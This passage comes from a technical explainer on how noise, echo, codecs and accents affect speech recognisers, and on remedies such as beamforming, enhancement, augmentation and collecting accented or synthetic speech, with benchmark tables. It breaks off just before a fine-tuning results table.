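Background noise does more harm when it resembles speech. Ayllon and colleagues tested 40 recognisers on clips with music or with noise such as chatter, traffic and restaurants. The ten best systems had WERs of 2.6 to 4.0% with music and 12.5 to 19.5% with noise. The clips came from different videos, so other differences between them may explain part of the gap. *Mapping ASR systems onto the human auditory spectrum*, a study of Arabic speech in noise, cites a similar pattern from earlier research, in which Whisper large-v3 beat native listeners in most kinds of noise but only matched them in pub noise.

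Another person talking nearby can make a voice assistant do the wrong thing even when it recognises every word. In an example from Ivry and colleagues, the user gives the street number as "fifteen", a bystander says "fifty", and the assistant treats the second number as a correction. Noise can also hide the start of a real correction, such as "fifty, sorry, fifteen", so that the assistant places the order before it has the right number.

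### What four metres do to a voice

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the speech with that of the noise, in decibels. Sound travelling directly from the mouth to the microphone spreads out, so its power falls to a quarter, a loss of about 6 dB, each time the distance doubles. Suppose a cook stands half a metre from a smart speaker while a fan runs, and the SNR is 25 dB. If the fan noise stays the same, the SNR is about 19 dB at one metre, 13 dB at two metres and 7 dB at four metres. At four metres, the cook's direct voice reaches the microphone with about one sixty-fourth of the power it had at half a metre.

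The estimate leaves out echoes. They fill a room fairly evenly, so the total speech level at the microphone falls by less than 18 dB. The echoes help little, though, because they arrive late and overlap the next sounds. Only a shorter distance or a less echoing room strengthens the direct voice relative to its echoes.

### One fault at a time in WildASR

*Back to Basics* (Tay, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured several of these faults separately. Its benchmark, WildASR, starts with recordings of real people reading sentences or holding conversations in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Software then adds one fault at a time, so the speaker and the words stay the same. This table gives the English WERs (%) for seven recognisers, and the median is the middle score.

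| Condition | Reading, average | Reading, median | Reading, worst system | Conversation, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 4.1 | 3.6 | 6.0 (Nova 2) | 19.9 |
| Reverberation times of 0.4 to 1.6 seconds | 9.5 | 5.1 | 31.0 (Nova 2) | 31.9 |
| Microphone 4 to 16 metres away | 15.8 | 6.5 | 71.0 (Nova 2) | 26.0 |
| Landline compression (G.711) | 10.4 | 4.2 | 48.3 (Qwen2-Audio) | 20.5 |
| Older mobile compression (GSM) | 5.2 | 4.3 | 8.8 (Qwen2-Audio) | 22.9 |
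| Short bursts of noise between stretches of speech | 6.7 | 5.5 | 11.3 (Scribe V1) | 87.6 |
| Clipping | 15.6 | 8.5 | 60.4 (Nova 2) | 30.6 |

In several rows, a single system accounts for much of the increase in errors. Without Nova 2, the average WER for distant reading would be 6.6% instead of 15.8%. Qwen2-Audio's errors rose from 5.8% to 48.3% with landline compression but only to 8.8% with GSM, which compresses speech more heavily, so loss of sound can't be the main reason. Something about the landline audio probably caused a different kind of failure. Nova 2 and Scribe V1 have successors, so the ranking is already dated, but any system could have a similar unexpected weakness. The median WER rose by less than a point with either phone codec, whereas phone-line sound doubled the average error rate in NatWest's CavaBench. A company that answers calls should test its recogniser on audio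 from its own phone system.

The distances are also longer than in most homes. Increasing the distance from 4 to 16 metres lowers the level of direct speech by another 12 dB.

Room echo alone seems to be a modest problem for large recognisers when people read or give short commands. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, a reverberation time of one second raised the WER on Meta's Fair-Speech recordings from 7.8% to 8.4% for Whisper large-v3 and from 4.7% to 5.0% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B. Echo can affect smaller models more. The Arabic study cites a finding that it adds 2 to 16 points to Whisper's WER, depending on model size. Echo also causes more errors in conversation, adding an average of 12 points in WildASR.

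An average error rate can look acceptable even after the system has become unusable for some requests. When Tay and colleagues gradually increased the reverberation for Qwen2-Audio, the 90th-percentile word error rate, which a tenth of recordings exceed, rose faster than the overall rate. They suggest setting a limit at the level of reverberation where the 90th-percentile rate starts to climb steeply. Beyond that limit, the assistant could ask the user to come closer instead of acting on a doubtful transcript.

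### Words that nobody said

The 87.6% error rate in the table is for conversational speech with three or five bursts of steady noise added, each 0.2 or 0.4 seconds long. The average error rates for Japanese and Korean were 139% and 141%, a sign that the recognisers were adding text.

Many recognisers produce a transcript one piece at a time, basing each piece on both the sound and the text so far. If the sound is missing or distorted, the text has more influence, and the recogniser may continue with words that often follow it in the training data. One system received a recording that stopped after "so Putin took the" and completed the sentence with a claim about the West. Another transcribed a clipped "ah yeah" as "I'm with breast". People can usually understand these recordings, and human annotators had an average error rate of 4.7% in a check on WildASR.

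Tay and colleagues also counted how often the invented or altered words changed the meaning. For English recordings cut off mid-sentence or mid-word, the rate was 6.1% to 12.4%, depending on the recogniser, and for complete utterances of fewer than six words it was 20.5% to 38.5%. They didn't publish a rate for clipping, and "ah yeah" may have been misheard partly because it is so short. The results for short utterances matter most for voice assistants, since "stop" and "next" are whole commands. A recogniser that adds a word to a cut-off "delete" could turn it into "delete all".

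Other kinds of recogniser also invent words. *The Anatomy of an ASR Hallucination* (2026) gives a WildASR example from a transducer, a design common in live transcription. After the noise bursts, "things about birds that still look like a dinosaur" became "things about her that look like a".

Lost packets have a similar effect to silenced audio, which *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* tested by blanking out 30% of each recording in several chunks. The WER on Fair-Speech rose to 33.9% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and 36.8% for Whisper large-v3, about 29 points above their clean results. The small version of Whisper added 51,797 extra words to its transcripts, 86% of them in loops that repeated the same phrase, while Qwen3-ASR-1.7B added 1,353. Real phone systems often fill short gaps with an estimate of the missing sound, so these figures are only a rough guide to performance on a bad line.

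Tests on clean recordings will mostly miss invented text. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) looks for two clear signs of it: the same piece of text at least six times in a row, or words where a detector finds no speech. These signs appeared in 54.7% of clips from AudioSet, a collection of YouTube audio with heavy background noise, in 2.9% of clips from meetings recorded at a distance, and in 0.1% of clips with clean audio. Many of the flagged AudioSet clips probably contain no speech. A home assistant picks up similar audio when it wakes by mistake, so a test set should include recordings of an empty kitchen with the extractor fan on. Developers can also run a speech detector first and discard any words transcribed where it finds no speech.

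### Faster speech and white noise in PAREDA

Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026), in *PAREDA*, recorded 3.9 hours of researchers discussing papers about language technology. They then sped up the recordings by half or added white noise, a steady hiss. These are the WERs (%) for the speakers with Australian, Indian and northern Chinese accents:

| Recogniser | Condition | Australian | Indian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
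| Whisper (OpenAI's service) | Unaltered | 18.2 | 9.6 | 15.0 |
| | 1.5 times the speed | 26.0 | 14.8 | 20.8 |
| | White noise | 22.5 | 14.7 | 21.1 |
| Phi-4 | Unaltered | 8.6 | 9.0 | 8.6 |
| | 1.5 times the speed | 20.8 | 16.2 | 23.0 |
| | White noise | 14.1 | 11.0 | 15.0 |
| CrisperWhisper | Unaltered | 5.1 | 4.1 | 4.4 |
| | 1.5 times the speed | 25.6 | 17.1 | 22.2 |
| | White noise | 10.9 | 9.5 | 27.7 |

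Speeding up the speech did more harm than adding noise in seven of the nine comparisons, but that result depends on how much the researchers sped up the speech and how loud they made the noise. They label the noise "-10dB" without saying whether it was 10 dB louder or 10 dB quieter than the speech. The fairly low error rates suggest it was quieter. Software that speeds up every sound equally also doesn't imitate people who talk fast, because they shorten some sounds more than others.

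CrisperWhisper's lead on the unaltered recordings is probably too large, because Jin and colleagues produced their reference transcripts by correcting CrisperWhisper's output, and any mistake the correctors missed would count in its favour. In the test by Ayllon and colleagues, CrisperWhisper's WER was 7.3% with background music but 57.2% with noise, one of the widest differences they found. A low error rate measured in a quiet room is a poor basis for choosing a recogniser that will be used in noise.

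White noise added 23 points to CrisperWhisper's WER for the Chinese speaker and 5 to 6 points for the other two speakers. The other two recognisers showed no difference of that size. The dataset has only one speaker for each accent, so the larger increase could be due to the accent, that person's voice or the original recording.

### Whether noise harms some accents more

If accent and noise simply add up, noise will raise the error rate by the same number of points for every accent. Any extra harm is the difference between the increases:

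extra harm = increase for the accent − increase for the comparison accent

*Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* provides the figures for one such calculation. The researchers took sentences that volunteers had read for Common Voice and added noise at an SNR of 10 dB. For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, the WERs (%) were:

| Accent | Recordings | Clean | With noise | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| African | 51 | 8.0 | 11.5 | 3.5 points |
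| Indian | 511 | 7.8 | 11.3 | 3.5 points |
| US | 1,193 | 5.8 | 7.4 | 1.6 points |
| England | 381 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 1.3 points |
| Australian | 98 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 0 points |
| Canadian | 99 | 4.6 | 3.9 | −0.7 points |

Noise therefore raised the error rate by 1.9 points more for Indian-accented speech than for US speech. The relative increase was also larger, at 45% against 28%, so the higher starting error rate doesn't fully explain the difference. But chance could account for much of it. Even in clean audio, the margin of error was about ±1.2 points for the Indian accent and ±0.7 for the US accent, and those margins were calculated as if every recording were independent. The researchers also singled out this recogniser because noise widened its accent gap the most among the nine they tested.

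Their measure, the highest group's WER divided by the lowest, rose from 1.82 to 2.96 with noise. This increase is less certain than it looks, because the noisy ratio compares 51 African-accented recordings with 99 Canadian ones, and the Canadian error rate fell with noise. Noise is unlikely to make anyone's speech easier to recognize, so that fall is presumably due to chance.

When the noise was as loud as the speech (0 dB), the ratio of error rates between ethnic groups on Fair-Speech shrank for most of the recognisers. The gap in percentage points can grow even as the ratio falls, so a smaller ratio does not mean that the noise affected the groups more equally.

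Long silences had less predictable effects. When the researchers inserted silence equal to 75% of each recording's length, Whisper large-v3's WER for speakers from England rose from 7.7% to 30.4%, mostly because of added words, while its WER for Indian accents fell from 19.2% to 14.5%. The Indian figure was already unstable in clean audio, where its 95% interval ran from 9% to 44% because a few recordings set off long repetitions. A pause can thus change which group has the most errors, and this won't show up in tests that trim silences from the recordings.

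For the cascades in *EVA-Bench*, the combined effect of noise and a synthetic French accent was roughly the sum of their separate effects. Together, the two studies suggest that combining noise and an accent does extra harm with some recognisers and little or none with others. A team can find out whether this affects its own product by testing each accent group in quiet and in noise, then comparing how much noise increases each group's errors.

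Poorer recordings can also create an apparent accent gap, but they don't seem to explain the gaps in Fair-Speech. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) adjusted for the estimated signal-to-noise ratio of each recording. The differences between ethnic groups remained in all 34 tests, and the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates grew by 15% on average. The estimate doesn't capture echo or distortion, which could still contribute to the gaps.

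### More microphones

The cheapest remedy is often to move the microphone closer to the user, or to turn down its input level if loud speech is clipping. If the user may be anywhere in the room, as with a smart speaker, it can help to combine the signals from several microphones. This technique is called beamforming, and its simplest form has three steps.

1. **Find the direction.** Sound from one side reaches the nearest microphone first. If two microphones are 7 centimetres apart, the delay is at most about 0.2 milliseconds.
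2. **Line up the signals.** Software delays the earlier signals so that the user's voice coincides in all of them.
3. **Add them.** The voice reinforces itself, while noise that differs between microphones partly cancels out.

With two microphones, the amplitude of the voice doubles, so its power rises fourfold. The power of unrelated noise only doubles. The SNR therefore improves by a factor of two, or 3 dB. In general:

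gain in dB = 10 × log₁₀ (number of microphones)

Four microphones raise the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) by 6 dB, and eight raise it by 9 dB. For the cook at four metres, four microphones would raise the SNR from 7 to 13 dB, the same gain as moving two metres closer.

Real gains can be smaller, because low-pitched noise is nearly identical at microphones that are close together and so adds up much as the voice does. More complex beamformers adjust how they combine the signals to cancel sound from one direction, such as that of a television. This can bring larger gains than the formula predicts, but it fails badly if the software mistakes the television for the user. Beamforming doesn't help a phone agent, because the call arrives as a single signal. Developers can measure the benefit for a device by saving every microphone's signal and comparing the recogniser's results on a single signal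 and on the combined version.

### Why cleaner sound can produce more errors

Speech enhancement software tries to remove noise from a recording. It typically splits the sound into short moments and narrow bands of pitch, estimates how much of each is speech, and turns down the rest. But a faint "f" looks much like noise. *Where Speech Enhancement Hurts Recognition* (2026) gives two common explanations for the resulting recognition errors: the software removes quiet speech cues that the recogniser needs, or it adds artificial sounds. A listener may still find the processed recording more pleasant and not notice that the "f" is missing.

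Enhancement used to help a great deal. *When Audio Separation Hurts Zero-Shot ASR* (2026) cites a system that used it to cut the word error rate by a relative 30% or more on single-microphone recordings from CHiME-4, a standard test of noisy speech. It also cites a later study of Whisper and other modern recognisers, in which some of the original noisy recordings produced fewer errors than the enhanced ones.

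*When De-noising Hurts* (2025) found a more consistent effect in medical recognisers. A widely available denoiser from the SpeechBrain toolkit increased the errors of every recogniser tested. Even on the original recordings, with no added noise, the error rate rose by 1.3 to 3.2 points. The researchers scored errors by meaning, so harmless differences in wording are unlikely to explain the increase. They tested only one denoiser, however, and another might do less damage.

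The change is probably because modern recognisers are trained on large amounts of noisy speech. They already handle moderate noise, but their training data contains little speech with pieces missing. Enhancement is therefore most likely to help when the recogniser's training data was mostly clean, when the noise is worse than anything in that data, or when developers have trained the enhancer and recogniser together. Training them together takes a lot of computation when the recogniser is large, and is impossible if a vendor supplies the recogniser as a closed service.

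Mixing some of the original recording back into the enhanced one is a cheaper option:

mixture = w × enhanced + (1 − w) × original

Suppose the enhancer removes all the noise but also the "t" in "next", and w is 0.7. The rest of the speech keeps its full strength, while the noise and the "t" return at 30% of their original amplitude. The noise is about 10 dB quieter, and the "t" stands out from it as well as it did originally. The best value of w varies with the recogniser and the noise, so developers need to choose it using recordings they won't use for the final test.

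Listening to an enhancer's output isn't a reliable way to choose one for a recogniser. *Automatic recognition of second language speech-in-noise* found that Whisper was at least as accurate as human listeners, but its responses differed substantially from theirs, especially at low signal-to-noise ratios. Conversely, *Too Good to Be True* warns that a robust recogniser can transcribe damaged speech correctly, so its error rate may not show that an enhancer has made the speech worse for people. A phone agent that sometimes passes callers to human staff could send the enhanced sound to the staff and the original to the recogniser.

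### Picking out the user's voice

Ordinary enhancement keeps speech, so it may also keep speech from a bystander or a television. Target-speaker extraction uses a sample of the user's voice to decide which speech to keep. One network converts the sample into a list of numbers that describes the voice, and a second uses them to separate the user's speech from everyone else's. On a smart speaker, the wake word could serve as the sample.

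The method can remove the wrong person's voice, for example when siblings sound alike. If one person wakes the device and another finishes the request, it may delete the second half. Like other enhancement, it can also damage faint sounds. Ivry and colleagues suggest testing it together with enhancement but give no results. Ayllon and colleagues state that such processing cannot remove background chatter at all, but their benchmark compares recognisers and doesn't test extraction software. Developers should compare task success with and without extraction for each accent group, because a network trained on a narrow range of voices may extract some accents less well.

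### Training on noise and echoes

Developers can also train the recogniser to handle poor audio instead of cleaning the audio first. They make degraded copies of clean, transcribed speech and reuse the original transcripts for the copies.

1. **Add an echo.** A recording of how a short click sounds in a room captures all of its reflections. Software applies the same reflections to the speech.
2. **Add noise at a chosen level.** To reach a target SNR, the software multiplies the noise by √(speech power / (noise power × 10^(SNR/10))). If speech and noise have equal power and the target is 10 dB, the factor is 0.32.
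3. **Imitate the equipment.** For a phone agent, this means applying the same compression as the phone line, and perhaps removing short pieces to imitate lost packets.
4. **Train on a mixture.** Some clean speech stays in the training set so that the recogniser doesn't get worse in quiet rooms.

There is strong general evidence that training on speech with noise or phone-line sound reduces errors, but the size of the benefit is hard to express as one number. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* reports that noise as loud as the speech raised the WER on Fair-Speech from 4.7% to only 7.4% for Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and from 7.8% to 12.1% for Whisper large-v3. Both models were trained on large and varied collections of speech, but they also have strong language models that help them guess obscured words, so training on noise can't explain the whole result. Fine-tuning gives a more direct comparison because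 the recogniser stays the same. When NatWest fine-tuned two recognisers on banking queries with phone-line sound, one improved by about two points and the other hardly changed.

A test that resembles the training data too closely exaggerates the gain. Jin and colleagues fine-tuned the medium version of Whisper on a broad collection of accented English, and its WER on PAREDA rose from 13.5% to 15.8%. Further training on PAREDA itself cut it to 4.5%. But with one speaker per accent, the test recordings came from the same three people as the training recordings, so the model may have learned their voices and favourite technical terms. The same problem arises with noise if one fan or room appears in both sets. A fair test uses noises, rooms and speakers absent from the training data, including some recorded in real kitchens or on real calls.

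## Collecting or synthesising speech from poorly served groups

Software can add fan noise or echo to clean recordings, but developers have very little recorded speech in some accents to start from. A team that has traced its errors to this shortage can record more people, reuse old recordings or generate accented speech with a synthesiser. Recording people usually takes the most time and money, and a badly planned collection is hard to fix after the recording sessions end.

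### Many speakers or many hours

With a fixed budget, a team can record many people briefly or a few people at length. Yong, Pratap and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Speaker Count, Duration, and Accent Diversity on Zero-Shot Accent Robustness*, compared the two by training a small version of Meta's MMS recogniser on a few hours of speech. They kept the total recording time constant, varied the number of speakers, and measured the share of characters the recogniser got wrong for accents absent from the training speech.

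| Language | Total speech | 5 speakers | 10 speakers | 15 speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 5 hours | 17.3% | 15.9% | 15.7% |
| Spanish | 5 hours | 7.8% | 7.5% | 7.2% |
| Mandarin | 2.5 hours | 60.3% | 51.6% | 39.9% |

Adding speakers reduced errors in all three languages, although most of the improvement in English came with the first ten speakers. Mandarin improved a lot, but the recogniser still got two characters in five wrong, so a more accurate one may improve much less. The English test also had only six speakers, one for each accent.

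Longer recordings also helped, provided that they came from several people. As Yong and colleagues increased the training speech to 40 hours, all from one American speaker, errors kept falling for other Americans but stayed at around 20% for non-native speakers.

The experiment's third variable was accent diversity. For English, Yong and colleagues started with 20 American speakers who recorded an hour each, then replaced up to four of them with speakers of other accents, such as Irish and Canadian, using one speaker per accent. Errors for non-native speakers fell slightly at first and then rose. In Mandarin, adding accents brought no benefit.

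None of the added accents was among those tested, so the result shows only that adding a few Irish or Canadian voices does little to help recognise a Korean speaker. It doesn't show that a Glasgow housing association can do without Scottish speakers. Yong and colleagues treat the performance of a recogniser trained on the test accents as the best achievable.

The experiment held hours constant, but a real project has a fixed amount of money, and every new speaker costs something to recruit. Suppose it costs £50 to find a speaker and explain the project, and £150 to pay for and transcribe each hour of speech. A budget of £20,000 then buys any of these:

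| Speakers | Time each | Total speech |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 hours 20 minutes | 117 hours |
| 100 | 1 hour | 100 hours |
| 200 | 20 minutes | 67 hours |

Recording 200 speakers instead of 100 leaves the team with a third less speech, but that can be worthwhile. In the Mandarin experiment, ten people recording for 10 minutes each produced a better recogniser than five recording for 30 minutes each, also with a third less speech. But Yong and colleagues never used more than 25 speakers, and each new voice may add little after the first hundred. The better reason to choose 200 is that the team can keep 40 people out of training to test the recogniser and still train on 160.

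### Planning the recordings

Recruiters tend to find the people who are easiest to reach. *AppTek Call-Center Dialogues* (2026) describes a test set of staged service calls in 14 English accents, with 10 to 16 speakers per accent. Recruiters found them through call-centre partners, freelancers and people who had recorded speech before. Nearly half the speakers were 30 or younger, and none was over 70. A housing association with many elderly tenants would have to find older speakers elsewhere, perhaps at tenants' meetings.

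Reading aloud is the cheapest way to collect speech because the text doubles as a draft transcript, but a script leaves out dialect grammar. Conversation includes it, though a recogniser trained only on conversation may get worse at other kinds of speech. *A Fine-tuned ASR Model for Historical American Dialect Recordings* reports on Whisper models fine-tuned on 344 hours of conversations that fieldworkers recorded across the southern United States between 1969 and 1983. The word error rate (WER) on other recordings from the same collection fell by an average of 37%, and the models also improved on African American English. The original models were generally better on read speech. For a phone agent, the closest match comes from giving people a situation to respond to, such as a broken boiler they need to report. Meta used this method for Fair-Speech.

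People should record on the devices and in the rooms where they would use the product, and the mix of devices and rooms should be similar for every group, as in an audit. *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance* (2024) found that differences in recording practice affected Whisper's results on a widely used collection of African American speech.

Transcribers should know the dialect and follow written rules, so that "he done changed it" doesn't become "he's changed it" in the training data. The rules should also cover hesitations. The organisers of a 2025 competition on disabled people's speech supplied two transcripts of each recording, one with hesitations and self-corrections and one without, so developers could choose the one that suited their product.

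Before anyone records, the consent form should state who will receive the speech, whether companies may use it, how long they may keep it and how to withdraw. It should also state that deleting a recording after withdrawal doesn't remove what a recogniser has already learned from it.

### Three collections and their measured gains

Project Elevate Black Voices, run by Howard University with money from Google, collects African American English speech. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois records people with conditions that affect their speech, such as Parkinson's disease, with support from Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Mozilla's Common Voice accepts recordings from volunteers in hundreds of languages.

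| | Elevate Black Voices | Speech Accessibility Project | Common Voice, English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speakers | Over 530 | About 1,130 | 99,724 |
| Hours | 600 | 1,090 | 3,766 |
| Speech | Answers to questions | Commands, sentences from novels, answers to questions | Read sentences |
| Payment | Up to $599 | $180 | None |
| Who can use it | Google and historically Black colleges | Approved applicants who sign an agreement | Anyone |
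| Published gain | None | Best challenge entry had a WER of 8.1%, against 17.8% for the baseline | None |

**Project Elevate Black Voices.** Google's recordings from its own products contain little natural African American English. Heldreth (2023) explains in *A partnership with Howard University to improve speech technology for Black voices* that many Black users change how they speak so that the products will understand them. A recogniser trained on those recordings would learn the adjusted speech.

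Howard University recruited speakers at community events in several cities, where Black panellists led discussions of technology and took questions about privacy. According to Washingtonian's *How Howard University Is Helping Tech Understand Black Speech* (2025), participants from 32 states answered questions such as "What are your hobbies?" over three weeks, and a Black-owned company transcribed the recordings. Howard owns the data and decides who else may have it, while Google has a licence to use it commercially.

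This 600-hour collection is a good model of how to recruit speakers and share control, but neither Howard nor Google has yet published any gain in recognition from it. The nearest result is in *ASR Benchmarking for AAVE*, a conference abstract by Howard researchers Akomoize, Aryal and Washington (2026). They report that fine-tuning on part of a collection of over 200 hours reduced errors, but they give no figures, describe the work as unfinished, and don't say whether the speech came from the same project.

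Participants in the Speech Accessibility Project record about 600 samples. The project pays them $60 for every 200, according to its *Frequently asked questions* page. A caregiver who helps can earn up to $90. At least one person listens to every recording before release. About 65 organisations use the data, according to the page *Conduct research through the project*.

The Speech Accessibility Project has the best evidence of a benefit, although it collects speech from people with disabilities rather than people with a particular accent. *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge* (Zheng, Phukon and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 22 teams could train on about 334 hours of speech from 424 people. The best entry had a WER of 8.11% on 50 new speakers reading or saying new sentences, compared with 17.82% for an unmodified Whisper large-v2. The winners had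 also switched to a different recogniser, Nvidia's Parakeet, so the improvement can't all be attributed to the data. Ten of the 22 teams did no better than the unmodified Whisper with the same recordings available to them.

A fairer measure of what the speech contributes comes from Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026), in *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, who tested one recogniser before and after fine-tuning on about 950 hours from the project. They sorted 124 new speakers by how many errors Whisper made on their speech. These are the shares of characters wrong, for sentences that didn't appear in training:

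| Speakers, by Whisper's error rate | Before | After | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5% | 2.4% | 1.9% | 20% |
| 5 to 15% | 5.6% | 4.0% | 27% |
| 15 to 30% | 17.0% | 10.9% | 36% |
| 30% or more | 51.9% | 30.6% | 41% |

The people with the worst recognition gained the most, but the recogniser still got nearly a third of their characters wrong.

Across all 124 speakers in the same study, fine-tuning removed about 35% of the errors on new sentences and about 84% on sentences that other people had read in training. A team that gives everyone the same script and then tests on it will therefore greatly overestimate its success. Repeating real commands such as "stop" is reasonable, since users will say exactly those words, but most other prompts should vary between speakers, and some should be kept out of training.

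Microsoft reported accuracy gains of 18% to 60% for its commercial Azure speech service, depending on the speaker's disability, according to an article from the Speech Accessibility Project (2025). The article doesn't explain how Microsoft calculated the gains. Microsoft also reran its usual tests on typical speech to check that results hadn't got worse for other customers.

Volunteers for Mozilla's **Common Voice** project read sentences into a website and check one another's recordings. *Common Voice Scripted Speech 25.0* (2026) lists 3,766 hours of English recordings, of which volunteers have checked about 2,752. The licence places the recordings in the public domain, but users must agree not to identify speakers or republish the dataset.

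The collection covers some accents thinly, which the total does not show. It has almost as many Scottish clips (68,091) as Australian ones (69,328), but the Scottish clips come from only 267 people, compared with 941 for the Australian clips. Welsh English has 119 speakers and about four and a half hours of speech, estimated from the average clip length. More than three-quarters of all speakers did not report an accent.

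The sentences are also unlike the requests people make to a voice assistant. Over 90% come from Wikipedia, and one of the published samples is "Pus collects in the renal pelvis and causes distension of the kidney." Mozilla has a separate collection of unscripted English, but *Common Voice Spontaneous Speech 3.0* (Mozilla Common Voice, 2026) lists only 18 hours from 596 people. Mozilla publishes no measurements showing that either collection improves recognition of any English accent. Common Voice is most useful as a free supplement for pronunciation, and a team still needs its own recordings of requests.

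### Synthetic accented speech

A synthesiser can produce thousands of sentences in an accent from a few real recordings. *Few-Shot Synthetic Accented Speech for ASR Fine-Tuning* (Halychanskyi, Bozdag and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to Indian and Korean English in four steps.

1. **Break down existing speech.** Software splits an American recording into its individual sounds and notes the length, pitch and loudness of each.
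2. **Learn a voice.** The researchers fine-tune a synthesiser on ten sentences, about 36 seconds in all, from one person with the target accent.
3. **Change the pronunciation.** A language model edits the list of sounds. For Indian English, for example, it changes the "w" in "will" to a "v".
4. **Speak the result.** The synthesiser reads the edited sounds in the new voice, and the original text serves as the transcript.

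They then fine-tuned an older recogniser, the base version of Meta's wav2vec 2.0, and tested it on real recordings of three speakers for each accent. Averaged over the three, the WERs were:

| Speech used for fine-tuning | Indian English | Korean English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 23.4% |
| 500 synthetic sentences, new voice only | 17.5% | 17.7% |
| 500 synthetic sentences, new voice and edited sounds | 16.9% | 15.8% |
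| Real accented recordings | 11.4% | 12.7% |

Synthetic speech removed about a third of the errors, and real speech removed about half. Synthetic speech also reduced errors for speakers whose voices the synthesiser had never copied.

Much of that gain had little to do with the accent. When Halychanskyi and colleagues replaced sounds at random instead of following the accent, the results were nearly as good for Indian English and only modestly worse for Korean English. The random versions were barely intelligible, and a small Whisper model got 93.4% of the words wrong in the Korean set. Even following a correct list of the sounds Indian speakers had used was usually less than one percentage point better than replacing sounds at random. The recogniser seems to benefit mainly from learning to tolerate unexpected sounds. *Learning from Real Stuttering* (2026), a study of synthetic Mandarin stuttering,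 similarly found that closeness to real speech doesn't by itself determine how much synthetic speech helps. A lower error rate is therefore no evidence that a synthesiser has reproduced an accent faithfully.

Mixing real and synthetic speech helped only when real speech was extremely scarce. With three real Indian English sentences, adding 500 synthetic ones cut the WER from 19.5% to 16.8%. With five Korean English sentences, it fell from 20.4% to 15.8%. But real speech alone overtook the mixture at about eight sentences (roughly half a minute of speech) for Indian English and about 25 (roughly a minute and a half) for Korean English.

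Those crossover points are probably too low for most products. The real training sentences came from the same carefully recorded collection as the test, so training on them also adapted the recogniser to the test's recording conditions. There were also always 500 synthetic sentences, so they outnumbered the real ones by about 60 to 1 at the Indian crossover. Halychanskyi and colleagues didn't try reducing the synthetic share as they added more real speech.

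In *Synthetic Audio Generation Framework for Air Traffic Control Speech Recognition* (2026), combining equal shares of real and synthetic speech worked slightly better than using either alone. Fine-tuning on 72 minutes of real radio speech gave a word error rate of 22.7%, compared with 24.2% for the best purely synthetic training set and 21.6% for the best mixture.

Producing synthetic speech may also take more real speech than it appears to. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Phoneme-Guided TTS Augmentation for ASR*, added synthetic sentences to training data in four languages. Portuguese, which had 26 hours of real training speech, gained the most. With one synthetic sentence for every real one, its WER on Common Voice fell from 49.1% to 40.1%. Arabic had 563 hours, and its WER on Common Voice didn't improve with any amount of randomly chosen synthetic text. But the researchers had trained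 their synthesiser on 627 hours of transcribed Portuguese, about 24 times what they gave the recogniser. Anyone who has that much speech should first try training the recogniser on it directly.

Synthetic speech is a cheap way to start for a team with only a few recordings of an accent. Once the team has an hour or more of real recordings, it can compare recognisers trained with different proportions of synthetic speech, including none. It has to test them on real speakers, because a recogniser can do well on a synthesiser's version of an accent and still make many errors on people who have that accent.

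### Objections to collecting more speech

The argument for collecting more speech is that poorly served users can't benefit from a recogniser that was never trained on speech from people like them. The gains for people with speech disabilities show how much targeted recordings can help. But speakers take on risks while companies receive much of the value. *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers* (2025), a review of earlier work, raises concerns about consent, ownership and treating speech as a commodity. It also notes that few of the studies checked the results with the community after training.

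Privacy is the hardest of these concerns to settle, because a voice can identify someone even after the project removes their name. Common Voice forbids identifying speakers, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. The Speech Accessibility Project has more control. Its *FAQ on using our data* explains that people who use the data sign an agreement and must delete a participant's recordings if that person withdraws. Speakers can also invent names and addresses, as they did in the AppTek calls, so that a leak would reveal less.

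Stricter protection also has drawbacks. Privacy laws prevent the Speech Accessibility Project from recruiting in Texas, Washington and its home state of Illinois. The project also withholds each participant's race, age and region, so outside researchers can't check whether the gains reach Black speakers with Parkinson's disease as well as white ones. In the 2025 competition, teams sent their recognisers to a private server that held the test recordings. The project could use the same arrangement to publish error rates by group without releasing anyone's details.

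Asking people to contribute speech without pay is harder to defend when a large company benefits most. Common Voice makes its data free to everyone, including small developers and the speakers' own communities. That is a fair exchange for people who want to support a public resource, but a company collecting speech only for its own product doesn't offer it and should pay. Payment alone doesn't give speakers a say in later uses, which is why Howard's ownership of its data matters. The drawback is that most outside researchers can't use that data to check Google's products. Mozilla Data Collective, a platform for sharing datasets, offers a compromise by letting owners keep their data and choose who may use it.

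The last objection is that a collection can represent a varied group by a single accent. Common Voice puts India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka under one label, and the 2024 reanalysis of African American speech confirmed that dialects differ even between neighbouring communities. A hundred hours from one city could improve average accuracy for the group while doing little for people elsewhere. Recruiters need labels, but they can set targets for different places within each one. If errors are then concentrated in one town, the team can recruit there instead of across the whole group.

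## Training and adapting the recogniser for many accents

Once a team has transcribed speech from the people its recogniser serves badly, the obvious next step is to fine-tune the model, or train it further on that speech. A program transcribes a batch of recordings, measures how far the output is from the correct text (the loss), and adjusts the model's internal numbers (the weights) to reduce the average loss. The benefit is hard to predict. Only one of NatWest's two fine-tuned recognisers clearly improved. Fine-tuning can also make a recogniser worse for people it used to serve well.

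### What fine-tuning gains and loses

Bagat, Illina and Vincent (2025), in *Mixture of LoRA Experts for Low-Resourced Multi-Accent Automatic Speech Recognition*, measured both effects with the small version of Whisper. They fine-tuned it on L2-ARCTIC, a collection of 24 second-language speakers who each read the same English sentences for about an hour. The speakers' first languages are Arabic, Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Spanish and Vietnamese. The test used speakers and sentences absent from training. A second test used LibriSpeech, a set of audiobook recordings by native speakers. The WERs (%) were:

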